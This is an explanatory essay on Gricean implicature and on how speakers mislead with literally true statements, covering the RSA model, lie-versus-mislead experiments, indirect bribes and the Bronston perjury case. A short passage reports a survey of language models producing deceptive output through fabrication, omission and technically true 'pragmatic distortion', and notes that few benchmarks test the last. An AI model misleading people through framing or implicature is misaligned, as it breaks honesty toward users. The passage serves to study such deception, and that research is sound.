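# How speakers exploit pragmatic listeners: misleading implicature, framing and non-cooperative speech

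## What does a listener add to a speaker's words?

Pragmatics, a field shared by linguistics and the philosophy of language, studies how people communicate more than their sentences literally mean. If someone empties a housemate's shampoo bottle and says "I used some of your shampoo," the sentence is true, because using all of it includes using some. But most owners would add "but not all" to what they heard and wrongly expect to find shampoo left.

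The philosopher H. P. Grice called such additions implicatures. An implicature is something a speaker conveys beyond the literal content of the words, which the listener infers from the speaker's choice to say that and not something else. A pragmatic listener draws these inferences, while a literal listener rules out only what contradicts the words, and so would leave open whether the bottle is empty. The pragmatic listener usually learns more, but only by assuming that the speaker is trying to help, and a speaker with other aims can exploit that assumption.

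### The cooperative principle and the step to "not all"

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, started from the observation that conversations are, to some degree at least, joint efforts. The participants recognise a common purpose, or at least a direction they both accept, and each expects the other to contribute what that purpose calls for at each point. Grice called this the cooperative principle and spelled it out in four groups of maxims:

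- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Grice's maxims describe what listeners assume about speakers, although they read like advice on good conversation. A speaker who is cooperative in Grice's sense shares the listener's conversational goal and so is truthful, relevant and as informative as needed. This kind of cooperation doesn't require friendship. Grice compared it to two people mending a car, who both want it to run even though each may be planning to drive off and leave the other stranded.

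Grice's explanation for why listeners presume that speakers are cooperative, which he himself called dull, is that people do in fact talk this way. They learned to do so in childhood, he said, and telling the truth is easier than inventing lies. He also hoped to show that cooperation is rational for anyone who cares about the goals of conversation, but was not certain the argument would work. Either way, listeners presume cooperation by default until they have evidence against it.

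*The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) gives the standard derivation of "not all" for a sentence about cookies. The derivation for the shampoo example is as follows.

1. The housemate said "some". He could have said "all", which is just as short and would have told the owner more about something the owner wants to know.
2. If he had known that he used all of it, he would have said "all". Here the listener assumes cooperation: the step holds only for a speaker who wants to be as informative as the owner needs.
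3. He knows how much he used.
4. So he did not use all of it.

Step 2 relies most on the assumption that the speaker is cooperative. Step 1 relies on it too, though less visibly, because it supposes that the housemate is addressing what the owner wants to know. Step 3 concerns the speaker's knowledge, not motives, and linguists call it the competence assumption. John Stuart Mill recognized the need for it by 1867, in a passage quoted in *Saying, meaning, and implicating*. If someone says he saw some of the children, Mill reasoned, we suppose that he did not see them all, because he would most likely have said so. But we can suppose this only if he knew whether the children he saw were all of them.

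Without step 3, the listener reaches a different conclusion from the same words. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Fred asks Gina whether she knows if all athletes smoke. If Gina answers "Some athletes smoke", she would normally convey that she doesn't know whether the rest do.

Grice listed four ways a speaker can fail to follow the maxims. A speaker may opt out openly ("my lips are sealed"). Two maxims may clash, as when someone says that a friend lives "somewhere in the South of France" because he does not know which town. A speaker may flout a maxim so blatantly that the listener looks for another meaning. For example, a teacher who recommends a philosophy student by praising only his English and attendance conveys that the student is no good at philosophy. Finally, a speaker may violate a maxim quietly, and Grice remarked that in some cases this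 is liable to mislead. The emptied shampoo bottle is an example of a quiet violation. The listener has no sign that anything is wrong, and so reasons as usual.

### Taking an implicature back

After saying "I used some of your shampoo", the housemate could add "In fact, I used all of it." This would sound odd, but he would not be contradicting himself. He would be if he added "In fact, I used none of it", because his first sentence entails that he used more than none, meaning that it cannot be true unless he did. A speaker can therefore cancel an implicature while standing by the sentence, but not an entailment.

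Grice derived this difference from the source of implicatures. They depend on the assumption that the speaker is observing the cooperative principle, and a speaker can always opt out of it, which can remove the extra meaning without changing what he said. For the same reason, a speaker can say something true while implicating something false.

The situation alone can cancel an implicature. Goodman and Stuhlmuller (2013) showed that the inference from "some" to "not all" can disappear when listeners know that the speaker has seen only part of the evidence. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) describes how participants interpreted sentences such as "some of the letters had checks inside" while the researchers varied whether the speaker had already opened all the letters. A speaker who still has unopened letters can't say "all", so his "some"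 tells the listener little about the rest. The participants evidently kept track of step 3. Listeners may not keep track of step 2 as well, since a speaker's motives are harder to see than unopened envelopes.

### Word scales, contexts and relevance

"Some" and "all" form a scale on which "all" is stronger, so a speaker who says "some" suggests that "all" does not hold. The word carries this implicature in a wide range of settings, and Grice called implicatures of this type generalized. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature discusses a well-known weakness in the Gricean derivation, which is that the maxims do not settle which unsaid sentences a listener compares with the spoken one. "Several athletes smoke" and "13% of all athletes smoke" are also stronger than "Some athletes smoke". The four steps of the derivation would work just as well with either, yet hardly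 anyone hears "some" as a denial of "several".

Other implicatures depend on which objects are in view. Suppose a speaker must pick out one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, with a single word. If she says "blue", she probably means the square, because she could have picked out the blue circle unambiguously by saying "circle". "Circle" is more informative than "blue" among these three objects, but it is not a stronger word in English generally. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that people seem to treat the two cases differently: it would be very odd to say that some students passed when you know that all did, but nobody would be much surprised to hear a speaker call the blue circle "blue".

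Some implicatures come from the expectation that a reply is relevant and do not depend on a stronger alternative the speaker could have used. In Grice's example, a driver says that he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was closed, so he implicates that it is, or at least may be, open and has petrol to sell. Similarly, someone who answers a party invitation with "I have to work" declines without saying so. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) sets out the premises of such an inference for Mary, whose reply to an offer of coffee does not literally accept or decline it. These premises include the expectation that she will do one or the other and the assumption that she is a rational communicator who follows the maxims. Without that assumption, a listener could not infer her answer from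 her remark.

### The same reasoning in three equations

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns this reasoning into probabilities. A listener reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a literal listener. Write $s$ for a possible state of the world, $u$ for an utterance and $P(s)$ for how likely the listener thinks $s$ before hearing anything. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to": one computes the right-hand side for every option and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the form that Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, give, the literal listener $L_0$ comes first:

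$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\cdot [\![u]\!](s)$$

The term $[\![u]\!](s)$ is 1 if $u$ is true in $s$ and 0 if it is false. The literal listener strikes out the states that the words exclude and leaves the others in proportion. The speaker $S_1$ knows the true state and chooses words for their effect on that listener:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

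Here $C(u)$ is the cost of the utterance, such as its length, and $\alpha$ is the speaker's rationality parameter. The higher $\alpha$ is, the more reliably the speaker picks the best utterance available. The pragmatic listener $L_1$ then works backwards from the utterance to the state:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\cdot P_{S_1}(u \mid s)$$

Scontras and colleagues match the parts of the speaker's rule to Grice's maxims. The speaker never says what is false (Quality), prefers utterances that leave fewer states open (Quantity) and avoids those that take more effort (Manner). The basic model has no separate term for Relation, but Goodman and Frank describe an extension that counts only information about the current topic.

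The shampoo example can be modelled with two equally likely states, "part used" and "all used", and two utterances, "some" and "all", each with zero cost. The probability that the speaker chooses an utterance is then proportional to the literal listener's belief in the true state after hearing it, raised to the power $\alpha$. Here $\alpha$ is 1.

"Some" is true in both states, so a literal listener who hears it gives each of them 0.5. "All" leaves only "all used", with probability 1. A speaker who used part of the bottle has only one true thing to say and always says "some". A speaker who used the whole bottle can truthfully say either, and the two options score 0.5 and 1. He therefore says "all" twice as often as "some", which makes "some" his choice one time in three. On hearing "some", the pragmatic listener weighs a speaker who would certainly have said it against one who would have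 said it a third of the time:

$$P_{L_1}(\text{part used} \mid \text{“some”}) = \frac{1}{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.75$$

| | Speaker who used all says "some" | Pragmatic listener's belief in "part used" | Literal listener's belief in "part used" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1$ | 1/3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.5 |
| $\alpha = 4$ | 1/17 | 17/18 ≈ 0.94 | 0.5 |

In the model, the implicature is a matter of degree. At $\alpha = 4$, the speaker who used everything says "some" only one time in 17, so the listener comes close to the unqualified "not all" that the four-step derivation gives.

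It also lets prior beliefs weaken the inference from "some" to "not all". Degen gives the example of Alex, who is known to devour any cookies in reach. A listener who hears that Alex ate some of them becomes less sure that Alex ate them all, but may still think that most likely. Similarly, suppose the shampoo's owner starts out 80 per cent sure that this housemate has finished the bottle. If the owner expects the same speaker as before, with $\alpha$ at 1, hearing "some" lowers that figure to about 57 per cent.

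The second equation assumes a cooperative speaker. His reward is the logarithm of the listener's belief in the true state, so he does better as the listener gets closer to the truth. Game-theoretic models of conversation usually build in cooperation by giving speaker and hearer the same utility function, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Optimality-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to Implicature*. The helpful speaker is also something the listener assumes, and Goodman and Frank describe the model as capturing listeners' "perhaps optimistic" assumptions about speakers. Raising $\alpha$ makes the listener more confident that the speaker is informative, regardless of what the actual housemate is doing. A modeller can give the speaker other goals. *Social reasoning about social reasoning*, a textbook chapter on politeness, adds a wish to make the listener feel good.

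*(RSA)^2* (2025) proves that the basic model's pragmatic listener gives zero probability to every state that the literal meaning excludes. This limit matters for any speaker who sticks to true statements, because the listener's pragmatic reasoning can only shift belief among the states that the words allow. The model has to be extended to cover irony and metaphor, but not to cover a speaker who says "some" when "all" is true.

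Goodman and Frank report an experiment with geometric shapes, much like the blue square and the blue circle, in which participants divided 100 dollars between the possible answers. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the average bets. Averages can hide differences between listeners, however, and Degen cites many studies in which listeners differ in how readily they go from "some" to "not all". The basic model also misses the contrast that Schwarz noticed. With $\alpha$ at 1, it predicts that a speaker who means the blue circle says "blue" one time in three, as often as a speaker who emptied the bottle says "some", although the second choice is much stranger.

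Theorists disagree about the literal listener. Degen calls it a "dummy" component that brings word meaning into the calculation, and does not claim that such listeners exist. *Conversational Implicatures* finds no useful place for it in Grice's scheme, in which the speaker expects the listener to look past the literal meaning from the start. That objection is reasonable if the literal listener is meant to describe how adults think, but the literal listener is still a useful baseline, because the difference between its 0.5 and the pragmatic listener's 0.75 measures what the assumption of cooperation adds. Some real listeners also come close to it. In one study that Goodman and Frank mention, most five-year-olds accepted "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all three horses had jumped.

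### Why machines need the same inferences

A machine can also be a literal listener, and it then serves its user poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* uses the question "Could you close the door?" to show how constantly people rely on implicature. The hearer usually closes the door instead of answering "Yes". A voice assistant that answered "Yes" would have understood the sentence but missed the request. Taking scalar words such as "some" literally can cause worse problems. A program told to delete some of the files in a folder could delete all of them and still have followed the literal instruction.

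Reading raises the same problem, because writers leave out whatever they expect readers to work out. If a report says that some of the letters contained cheques, a system summarising it has to decide whether to add "not all". To do that, it must judge whether the writer knew what was in every letter and would have said "all" if that were true. Researchers have built RSA-style reasoning into language-processing systems. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) pairs artificial speakers and listeners, some literal and some pragmatic, in a game where the listener must find the right image from a message. The equations are hard to scale up because the speaker's rule compares each utterance with every alternative, and a natural language has infinitely many. It is also safer to assume cooperation for some of a machine's inputs than for others. A person giving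 it instructions normally wants it to understand, but whoever wrote a web page or email that it reads while following them may want something else.

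## How can a speaker mislead without saying anything false?

The housemate who emptied the shampoo bottle misled its owner with one true sentence. He used a misleading implicature, which is one that the speaker believes is false but wants the listener to draw. Words like "some" are one way to do this. Listeners also expect many other things of cooperative speakers, and a manipulative speaker can exploit any of these expectations.

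### Techniques and the inferences they rely on

The housemate used a weaker word where a stronger one on the same scale was true. People can do the same with numbers. Weissman and Terkourafi (2018), in *Are false implicatures lies?*, describe Molly, who ate all six of her roommate's cupcakes. When the roommate asks about them, Molly says "I ate three." This is true, because anyone who has eaten six cupcakes has eaten three, but the roommate will assume that three is the full number.

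A speaker can mislead with a true but evasive answer because listeners expect a reply to answer the question. In an example that Weissman and Terkourafi take from the philosopher Andreas Stokke, a neighbourhood holds a Community Week in which people help each other with chores. Jasper spends it repairing his own roof. When Doris, whom he wants to impress, later asks how he helped out, he says "I fixed a roof." She assumes he is answering her question and infers that the roof was somebody else's. The phrase "a roof" supports that inference, since people normally say "my roof" when they mean their own. Similarly, in the Bronston perjury case, a witness asked about his own Swiss bank accounts truthfully replied that his company had once had one.

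An irrelevant reply can mislead because the listener looks for a way to make it relevant. Suppose Mary, who has just started dating John, went out last night with her ex-boyfriend Gabe. If John asks whether she has seen Gabe lately and she replies that Gabe has had the flu for two weeks, she hasn't said whether they met. John will probably conclude that the illness kept them apart, because he sees no other reason for her to mention it.

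The expectation of relevance can mislead even when nobody has asked a question. In a story that the linguist Jörg Meibauer discusses, a ship's captain writes in the log that the mate is drunk. A few days later the mate retaliates by writing, "Today, October 14th, the captain is not drunk." Readers will assume that the entry was worth making and conclude that the captain is usually drunk.

A speaker can mislead with selective evidence because listeners assume that a helpful speaker's list is complete. Reboul (2021), in *Truthfully Misleading*, gives the example of someone who asks who came to a birthday party and hears "John and Paul." If Belinda and Samantha came too, the answer is true, but the listener will think they stayed away. A seller who reports two good surveys of a house but not a third, bad one misleads in the same way, because the buyer expects a helpful seller to mention anything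 that matters.

A vague answer can give a false impression of what the speaker knows. In Grice's example, a speaker says that a friend lives "somewhere in the South of France" because he does not know the town. A speaker who knows the exact address can give the same answer, and the listener will wrongly conclude that he doesn't know it.

The order and tone of a sentence can mislead as well. People who hear "I won the lottery and bought a house" assume that the lottery came first, though the sentence would still be true if it did not. In an example that Meibauer traces back to an Agatha Christie novel, Charles crashes his car on purpose to get sympathy. When a passer-by asks if he had an accident, he answers sarcastically that no, he crashed it deliberately. His answer is true, but his tone makes the passer-by believe the crash was an accident.

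### Covert violation, opting out and omission

In Grice's terms, these speakers violate a maxim quietly, though any of them could have opted out openly. If Mary had said that she would rather not talk about Gabe, John would have had no reason to infer that she hadn't seen him, but he would have known that she was holding something back and might well have guessed the truth. Pinker, Nowak and Lee, in *The logic of indirect speech*, describe questions where one answer would be damaging, the other would be a lie, and a refusal to answer amounts to a confession. A true but misleading reply lets the speaker avoid all three, provided that the listener doesn't notice the evasion.

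The communication scholar Steven McCornack built information manipulation theory on Grice's passing remark about quiet violations. In the late 1980s, deception researchers usually told participants either to lie or to tell the truth. McCornack instead described situations that had led other students to lie and asked his participants what they would say. He had expected to sort the answers into true and false, but the typical answer mixed the two. His theory, published in 1992, classifies deceptive messages by the maxim they covertly violate. Violating Quality means including false information, but a speaker can also mislead without saying anything false, by leaving out relevant information (Quantity), bringing in something irrelevant (Relation) or being vague or ambiguous (Manner).

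McCornack and his colleagues found that violating any of the four maxims made messages seem more deceptive to American participants, and that violating Quality had the largest effect. In a later study in Hong Kong, participants saw violations of Quality and Relation as deceptive, but not violations of Quantity or Manner. The maxims may therefore be useful for classifying messages in any culture, but not for predicting which ones people will find deceptive.

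Scott Jacobs and his colleagues objected in 1996 that the theory catalogues ways of manipulating information but does not address how speakers create deceptive implicatures. In the shampoo example, a housemate who says nothing about the bottle withholds the same fact as one who says "I used some", but only the second gives the owner a new reason to think there is shampoo left. Researchers call it paltering when a speaker actively uses true statements to create a false impression, rather than just staying silent. McCornack later said that his original framework wasn't really a theory. In 2014, he and his colleagues replaced it with an account of how people produce deceptive talk. On this account, speakers most commonly deceive by editing out awkward information as they speak, sometimes before they have formed any definite plan to deceive.

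*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the misleading outputs of language models into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", which covers technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implicature. It counts an output as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs, whether or not the model has any aim. All 50 benchmarks surveyed in the paper test for fabrication and nine test for omission. Only three touch on pragmatic distortion, and none makes it the main focus. One difficulty is that a tester can check a fabricated claim against the facts, but has to judge what a reader would infer from a technically true one.

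### Is a misleading implicature a lie?

On the traditional definition, people lie when they assert something they believe is false in order to deceive. Jasper wanted Doris to believe something false, but he never asserted it. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether he lied.

Meibauer extended the definition of lying to cover implicature, so that a speaker who asserts something lies if he believes it false or uses it to implicate something he believes false. He argues that speakers intend their implicatures and intend listeners to work them out, so they can lie with them as they can with assertions. By this definition, the mate lied in the log if the captain is normally sober.

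The linguist Marta Dynel confines lying to what the speaker says and calls all other deception deception without lying. She also warns against treating all implicatures alike, because they vary so much. Her view requires a way to decide what a speaker has said, and the philosopher Jennifer Saul proposed a test. Material that listeners supply from the context counts as part of what the speaker said only if the sentence could not be true or false without it. "I fixed a roof" can be true or false without specifying whose roof it was, so by Saul's test Jasper misled Doris but did not lie to her.

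Reboul notes that people usually condemn lying more than misleading, and connects this with what a speaker does in asserting something. A liar deceives the listener about his own commitment to what he asserts as well as about the facts, while someone who merely misleads deceives only about the facts. Saul draws a firm line between the two but argues that misleading is in general no better than lying when everything else is equal. Whether by lying or misleading, the housemate intentionally leaves the shampoo's owner with the same false belief and the same empty bottle.

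Weissman and Terkourafi tested how ordinary people use the word "lie". They analysed answers from 60 native English speakers in the United States, who each read 15 short stories and rated whether a character had lied, from 1 ("definitely not a lie") to 7 ("definitely a lie"). Each story had three versions that ended with the same dialogue. In one story, Alex reports that Sarah "picked up a hammer and broke a statue." In the honest version, Sarah broke the statue with the hammer, and in the lying version she never broke it. In the misleading version, she picked up the hammer, walked over to the statue and kicked it to the floor.

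Honest versions had an average rating of 1.41 and lies 6.18. Misleading versions averaged 3.01, which is closer to honesty than to lying, but the ratings differed greatly from story to story. (These averages leave out the sarcasm story, where even the honest version requires the speaker to say something literally false.)

| What the speaker said | What had happened | Average rating of the misleading version |
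|---|---|---|
| "I ate three" | Molly ate all six cupcakes | 6.5 |
| Gabe has had the flu for two weeks | Mary went out with Gabe last night | 2.8 |
| Sarcastically, that he crashed his car deliberately | Charles did crash it deliberately | 2.65 |
| "I won the lottery and bought a house" | The speaker bought the house first | 1.9 |

Participants clearly rated only two of the 15 misleading versions as lies: Molly's, and one that said someone "drank and drank" when they had not drunk to excess. The misleading version of the story that tested quantifiers (words such as "some") was rated between honesty and lying. Its rating was significantly below the midpoint of the scale, but significantly different from the ratings of both the honest and the lying versions of that story.

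Molly's high score may have more to do with number words than with implicature. Many linguists now think that "three" means exactly three, at least in contexts like this one. If so, Molly's statement was false and she told an ordinary lie. In an earlier experiment, Doran and colleagues found that people treat some types of implicature as closer than others to what the speaker said. They gave participants a sentence along with the facts and asked whether the sentence was true. Participants who called a literally true sentence false because of what it implied were treating the implicature as part of what the speaker had said. Even when they had to judge from the viewpoint of a character who takes everything literally, participants did this between 15 and 63 per cent of the time, depending on the type of implicature. Weissman and Terkourafi found a moderate correlation (0.49) between their own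 ratings and data from Doran and colleagues. The more readily people counted a type of implicature as part of what the speaker said, the more readily they tended to call a false one a lie.

Weissman and Terkourafi tested whether participants were reacting to how dishonest each character seemed rather than to the wording. They showed 40 other people the misleading stories without the final dialogue and asked how likely the character was to try to lie. The answers did not correlate significantly with the lie ratings. People strongly expected Mary to lie about her date with Gabe (3.65 out of 4), yet her evasive reply scored only 2.8 out of 7 as a lie.

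These results count against the claim that all misleading implicatures are lies, but the experiment had only one story for each type of implicature, so different stories might have changed the ratings. In a later experiment with 400 participants and 14 stories, participants judged the misleading implicature to be a lie in ten of the stories. Their ratings closely followed how committed they thought the speaker was to the implied claim. Meibauer (2023), in *On commitment to untruthful implicatures*, takes the growing evidence of this kind to show that average speakers do count untruthful implicatures as lies, and that their judgment depends on the degree of commitment. If he is right, speakers can expect the defence that their words were literally true to work only when the implied claim was loose enough for people to doubt that they were committed to it.

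### Why imply something instead of asserting it?

An implicature is a less reliable way to create a belief than an assertion, since the listener may fail to draw it. The usual explanation is that speakers take that risk for plausible deniability. Pinker and colleagues worked this out for a driver who considers bribing a police officer to avoid a ticket. The driver doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt. He can say nothing about a bribe, offer money openly, or hint that "maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here." A corrupt officer understands the hint and accepts. An honest officer also understands it but couldn't prove in court that the driver meant a bribe, so the officer just writes the ticket.

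Suppose that the bribe costs 50 dollars, the ticket 100 and an arrest 500, and that half of the officers are honest.

| | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Average cost to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | Ticket: 100 | Ticket: 100 | 100 |
| Offer openly | Bribe: 50 | Arrest: 500 | 275 |
| Hint | Bribe: 50 | Ticket: 100 | 75 |

More generally, let $q$ be the share of honest officers, and let $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the costs of the bribe, the ticket and the arrest. Saying nothing costs $c_1$, an open offer costs $q c_2 + (1-q)c_0$ on average, and a hint costs $q c_1 + (1-q)c_0$ on average. Since $c_0 < c_1 < c_2$, hinting has the lowest average cost whenever some officers are honest and some are not.

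This result depends on a corrupt officer acting on less evidence than an honest one. Lee and Pinker (2010), in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, imagine a corrupt officer who takes the money once he is 80 per cent sure that the driver is offering a bribe, and an honest one who makes an arrest only at 99 per cent. The driver should then choose words that leave the officer between 80 and 99 per cent sure. The honest officer's caution is reasonable, because some innocent drivers make the same remarks and a false arrest could have serious consequences.

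If honest and corrupt officers were equally likely to act on any given wording, hinting would never be the best choice. A more direct offer would raise the chance of a successful bribe and the chance of an arrest in the same proportion, so the driver should either offer openly or say nothing. An open offer would make sense only if the proportion of honest officers, $q$, were below $(c_1 - c_0)/(c_2 - c_0)$, which is one in nine with the costs above.

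The driver is not trying to mislead the corrupt officer, who understands him correctly. Reboul applies the same reasoning to deception, where the speaker wants protection in case the listener discovers the truth. If the shampoo's owner complains, the housemate can point out that he never said any was left. He can also claim that he hadn't noticed the bottle was empty, because someone who didn't know would also have said "some". Someone who spoke about his own affairs would find it harder to plead ignorance. A flat assertion is even harder to explain away. In December 2012 the French budget minister Jérôme Cahuzac told parliament that he did not have and had never had a foreign bank account. When his accounts in Switzerland, Singapore and the Isle of Man came to light, he could not say that his listeners had read too much into his words.

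Some evidence suggests that people choose their words strategically. Lee and Pinker asked 114 people which wording a speaker would be most likely to use in various situations. For a sexual proposition, 91 per cent chose an indirect wording, as did 86 per cent for a threat and 58 per cent for a bribe. When the speaker was asking a colleague for a favour, only 21 to 34 per cent did so, even if the favour was large and the colleague was a superior the speaker hardly knew. Most preferred a polite but explicit request, so politeness alone doesn't explain why people hint. The clearest difference is that a colleague's reaction to a request for help is fairly predictable, while a bribe or a proposition may meet with either agreement or outrage.

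In a second experiment, 23 Harvard students imagined driving through a fictional former Soviet republic and divided 100 points among four ways of approaching a police officer, from very vague to overt. As the model predicts, they chose less direct wordings when more of the officers were honest and more direct ones when the ticket was relatively expensive. They also thought a corrupt officer was more likely to accept a veiled offer than an honest officer was to make an arrest over it. The model depends on this assumption.

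But the students often stayed vague even when they knew that every officer was corrupt. An open offer then carried no risk of arrest, so the financial model cannot explain their caution. Lee and Pinker suggest that an open bribe also causes emotional discomfort, because it treats a person in authority as a trading partner. This would explain why people are also vague when no law is involved. A magazine writer assigned to bribe his way to restaurant tables without a reservation always hinted, although he risked only offending the head waiter. The explanation is plausible, but emotional discomfort is harder to measure than fines, and including it makes the theory harder to refute.

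People also hint when the meaning is obvious. In a third experiment, all but one of 31 students said that an officer would be 100 per cent certain of a driver's meaning if the driver openly offered a bribe. For a thinly veiled offer, the most common answer was 99 per cent. Lee and Pinker conclude that deniability can be useful even when it isn't plausible, because both sides can go on acting as if nothing had happened. They had also predicted that the meaning of an indirect request would become less certain as it spread through gossip, which would protect the speaker's reputation. But participants expected a woman's friend who only heard about a veiled proposition to be more certain of its meaning than the woman herself. All three experiments asked people to judge imaginary situations, so they show what people think a sensible speaker would do, not how often real speakers get away with hinting.

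Speakers who mislead seem to face milder consequences when the truth comes out than speakers who say something false. Reboul describes experiments by Mazzarella and colleagues in which participants learned that a speaker had given them false information. Participants punished speakers more, and were less willing to trust them again, when the speakers had asserted the information than when they had only implied it.

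Reboul also proposes that implicatures have an advantage before anyone discovers the truth. Listeners check what others tell them by judging whether the source is honest and competent and whether the claim fits their existing beliefs. They tend to give more weight to their own opinions and conclusions. Because listeners have to infer an implicature, they may treat it partly as their own conclusion and examine it less critically than if the speaker had stated it.

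If this is right, implicature would be especially useful for deceiving careful listeners, but none of the experiments Reboul cites tests this directly. Those by Mazzarella and colleagues measured punishment and trust after the falsehood came to light. The others, by Vullioud and colleagues, compared confident speakers with hesitant ones. Participants believed the confident speakers more often, and punished them more when both turned out to be wrong. Greater confidence signals greater commitment, and a speaker is less committed to what he implies than to what he asserts, so this evidence suggests that an implicature should be less persuasive than an assertion. Reboul acknowledges this drawback and suggests that the listener's part in the inference makes up for at least some of it. But people may not treat an implicature as their own idea. Doris would not have concluded that Jasper had fixed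 a neighbour's roof if she hadn't trusted him to answer her question, so any doubts about his honesty should weaken her inference too. A direct test would give one group a false claim as an assertion, let another infer it from a true sentence by the same speaker, and compare how many in each group believed it.

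## What becomes of implicatures when speaker and listener have opposed aims?

Listeners can draw implicatures even from speakers they distrust. Suppose John suspects that Mary is seeing Gabe and asks her about it. When she replies that Gabe has had the flu for two weeks, John takes her to mean that she hasn't seen him. He may not believe it, but he knows what she wants him to think, and he will feel misled if he learns the truth. In *Truthfulness and Gricean Cooperation*, Stokke finds that people routinely draw implicatures from remarks they recognise as untruthful. Grice derived implicatures from the assumption that the speaker is cooperating, so a speaker whom nobody trusts shouldn't be able to convey any. These cases suggest that implicatures either don't depend on cooperation or depend on it less directly than his derivation implies.

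### The Bronston case

Philosophers and linguists usually discuss this puzzle through the perjury case of Samuel Bronston. He was the sole owner of a company that made films in Europe. In 1962 the company had 37 bank accounts in five countries. In June 1964 it sought an arrangement with its creditors. Two years later Bronston testified under oath at a hearing about the company's assets.

A creditor's lawyer asked Bronston whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks. He said, "No, sir." The lawyer asked whether he had ever had any, and Bronston answered, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." The lawyer then asked about nominees who might hold Swiss accounts for him, and Bronston said he had none and never had.

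All of this was true. But from October 1959 to June 1964 Bronston had also had a personal account in Geneva, and had moved more than $180,000 through it. The government prosecuted him for perjury. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him for a literally true answer if, in context, it amounted to a false statement. The judge gave the example of someone who enters a shop 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, says five.

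The jury convicted Bronston, and a divided appeals court upheld the verdict. The court reasoned in *United States v. Bronston* that he must have understood the question, because bringing up "the company" showed he knew "you" meant him personally, or at least included him.

In January 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed Bronston's conviction. The perjury statute applies to a witness who "states" something he does not believe, and the Court refused to extend it to a witness who only implies it. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that Bronston's answer implied that he had never had a personal account, and that people might reasonably draw that conclusion in casual conversation. In a footnote, Burger reconstructed the inference much as Grice would have. Competent witnesses don't usually give irrelevant answers, so the lawyer may have looked for a link between his question and the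 company's account, and the only link would be an unspoken denial that Bronston had ever had a personal one.

But Burger wrote that the same irrelevance should have alerted the lawyer, and that one more question would have settled the matter. The Court also worried about honest witnesses, who often misunderstand a question or answer a different one under pressure. They might be afraid to testify if a jury could convict them for what it thought they had meant to imply.

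The ruling does not protect every misleading answer that seems literally true. The Court doubted that "five times" would be "technically true" in the judge's illustration, because it answers the question with the wrong number. Participants in Weissman and Terkourafi's study reacted the same way to Molly's "I ate three". The Court also distinguished testimony from fraud, where the law more readily punishes people for creating a false impression out of true statements. A lawyer can keep questioning a witness, whereas a swindler chooses and arranges the facts himself. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a man had said he borrowed $110,000 from a bank when his loans came to $219,000. The Court held that a law against false statements doesn't cover misleading but true ones, and left a lower court to decide whether his statement was false.

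### Where Grice's derivation stops

*Strategic conversation* (Asher and Lascarides, 2013) builds a theory of implicature around Bronston's answer. It describes the questioner as a prosecutor who already believes that Bronston had a Swiss account. The real questioner was a creditor's lawyer, and the Court's opinion doesn't suggest that he knew about the Geneva account. The paper's version works better as a thought experiment than as history, but only that version raises the puzzle.

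They first restate Grice's maxims as rules that normally hold. Sincerity means that speakers believe what they say, and Competence that listeners come to share the speaker's belief. Under the most important rule, Strong Cooperativity, someone who learns of another person's conversational goal will normally adopt it or say why they can't. The inference from "some" to "not all" depends on this rule because the listener has to assume that the speaker wants them to have the answer.

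The prosecutor can't reason this way. He thinks Bronston had an account, and people generally know about their own accounts, so he can't suppose that Bronston believes he never had one. He must conclude that Bronston isn't trying to give a true and informative answer, and so hasn't adopted the prosecutor's goal. Strong Cooperativity then fails, and with it the only reason to treat the remark about the company as an answer. On this theory, Bronston might as well have said "I refuse to answer" or "I'm six feet tall." Yet everyone hears his remark as something close to a "no".

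Asher and Lascarides argue that even Bronston's plain "No, sir" is difficult to explain with Grice's principles alone. "No" has to respond to something, and it could have responded to many earlier statements at the hearing. A listener who relies only on Grice's principles connects it to the latest question by assuming that the witness wants to answer it. A prosecutor who knows that the witness is lying can't assume this, but he still understands the lie.

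### Cooperating in form only

Their solution separates three levels of cooperation. Basic cooperativity means using words with their ordinary meanings, so that others can understand them. Rhetorical cooperativity means making the moves a cooperative speaker would make, whatever one's real aims. For example, a rhetorically cooperative reply to a question implies either an answer or that the speaker doesn't know it. Gricean cooperativity also requires sharing the other person's goal. Bronston was rhetorically cooperative, which made him look like a helpful witness.

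A reporter once asked Sheehan, a senator's representative, whether there was a reason the senator wouldn't say if someone else had bought him suits. Sheehan replied that the senator had reported every gift he had ever received. When the reporter objected that this wasn't her question, he repeated the sentence word for word. She could understand his words, but Asher and Lascarides think he implied neither an answer nor that he didn't know it.

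People can also share a goal without being rhetorically cooperative. If one friend suggests driving to a restaurant and another says "But there's no parking", the second friend is rejecting the plan, even though both want to eat there.

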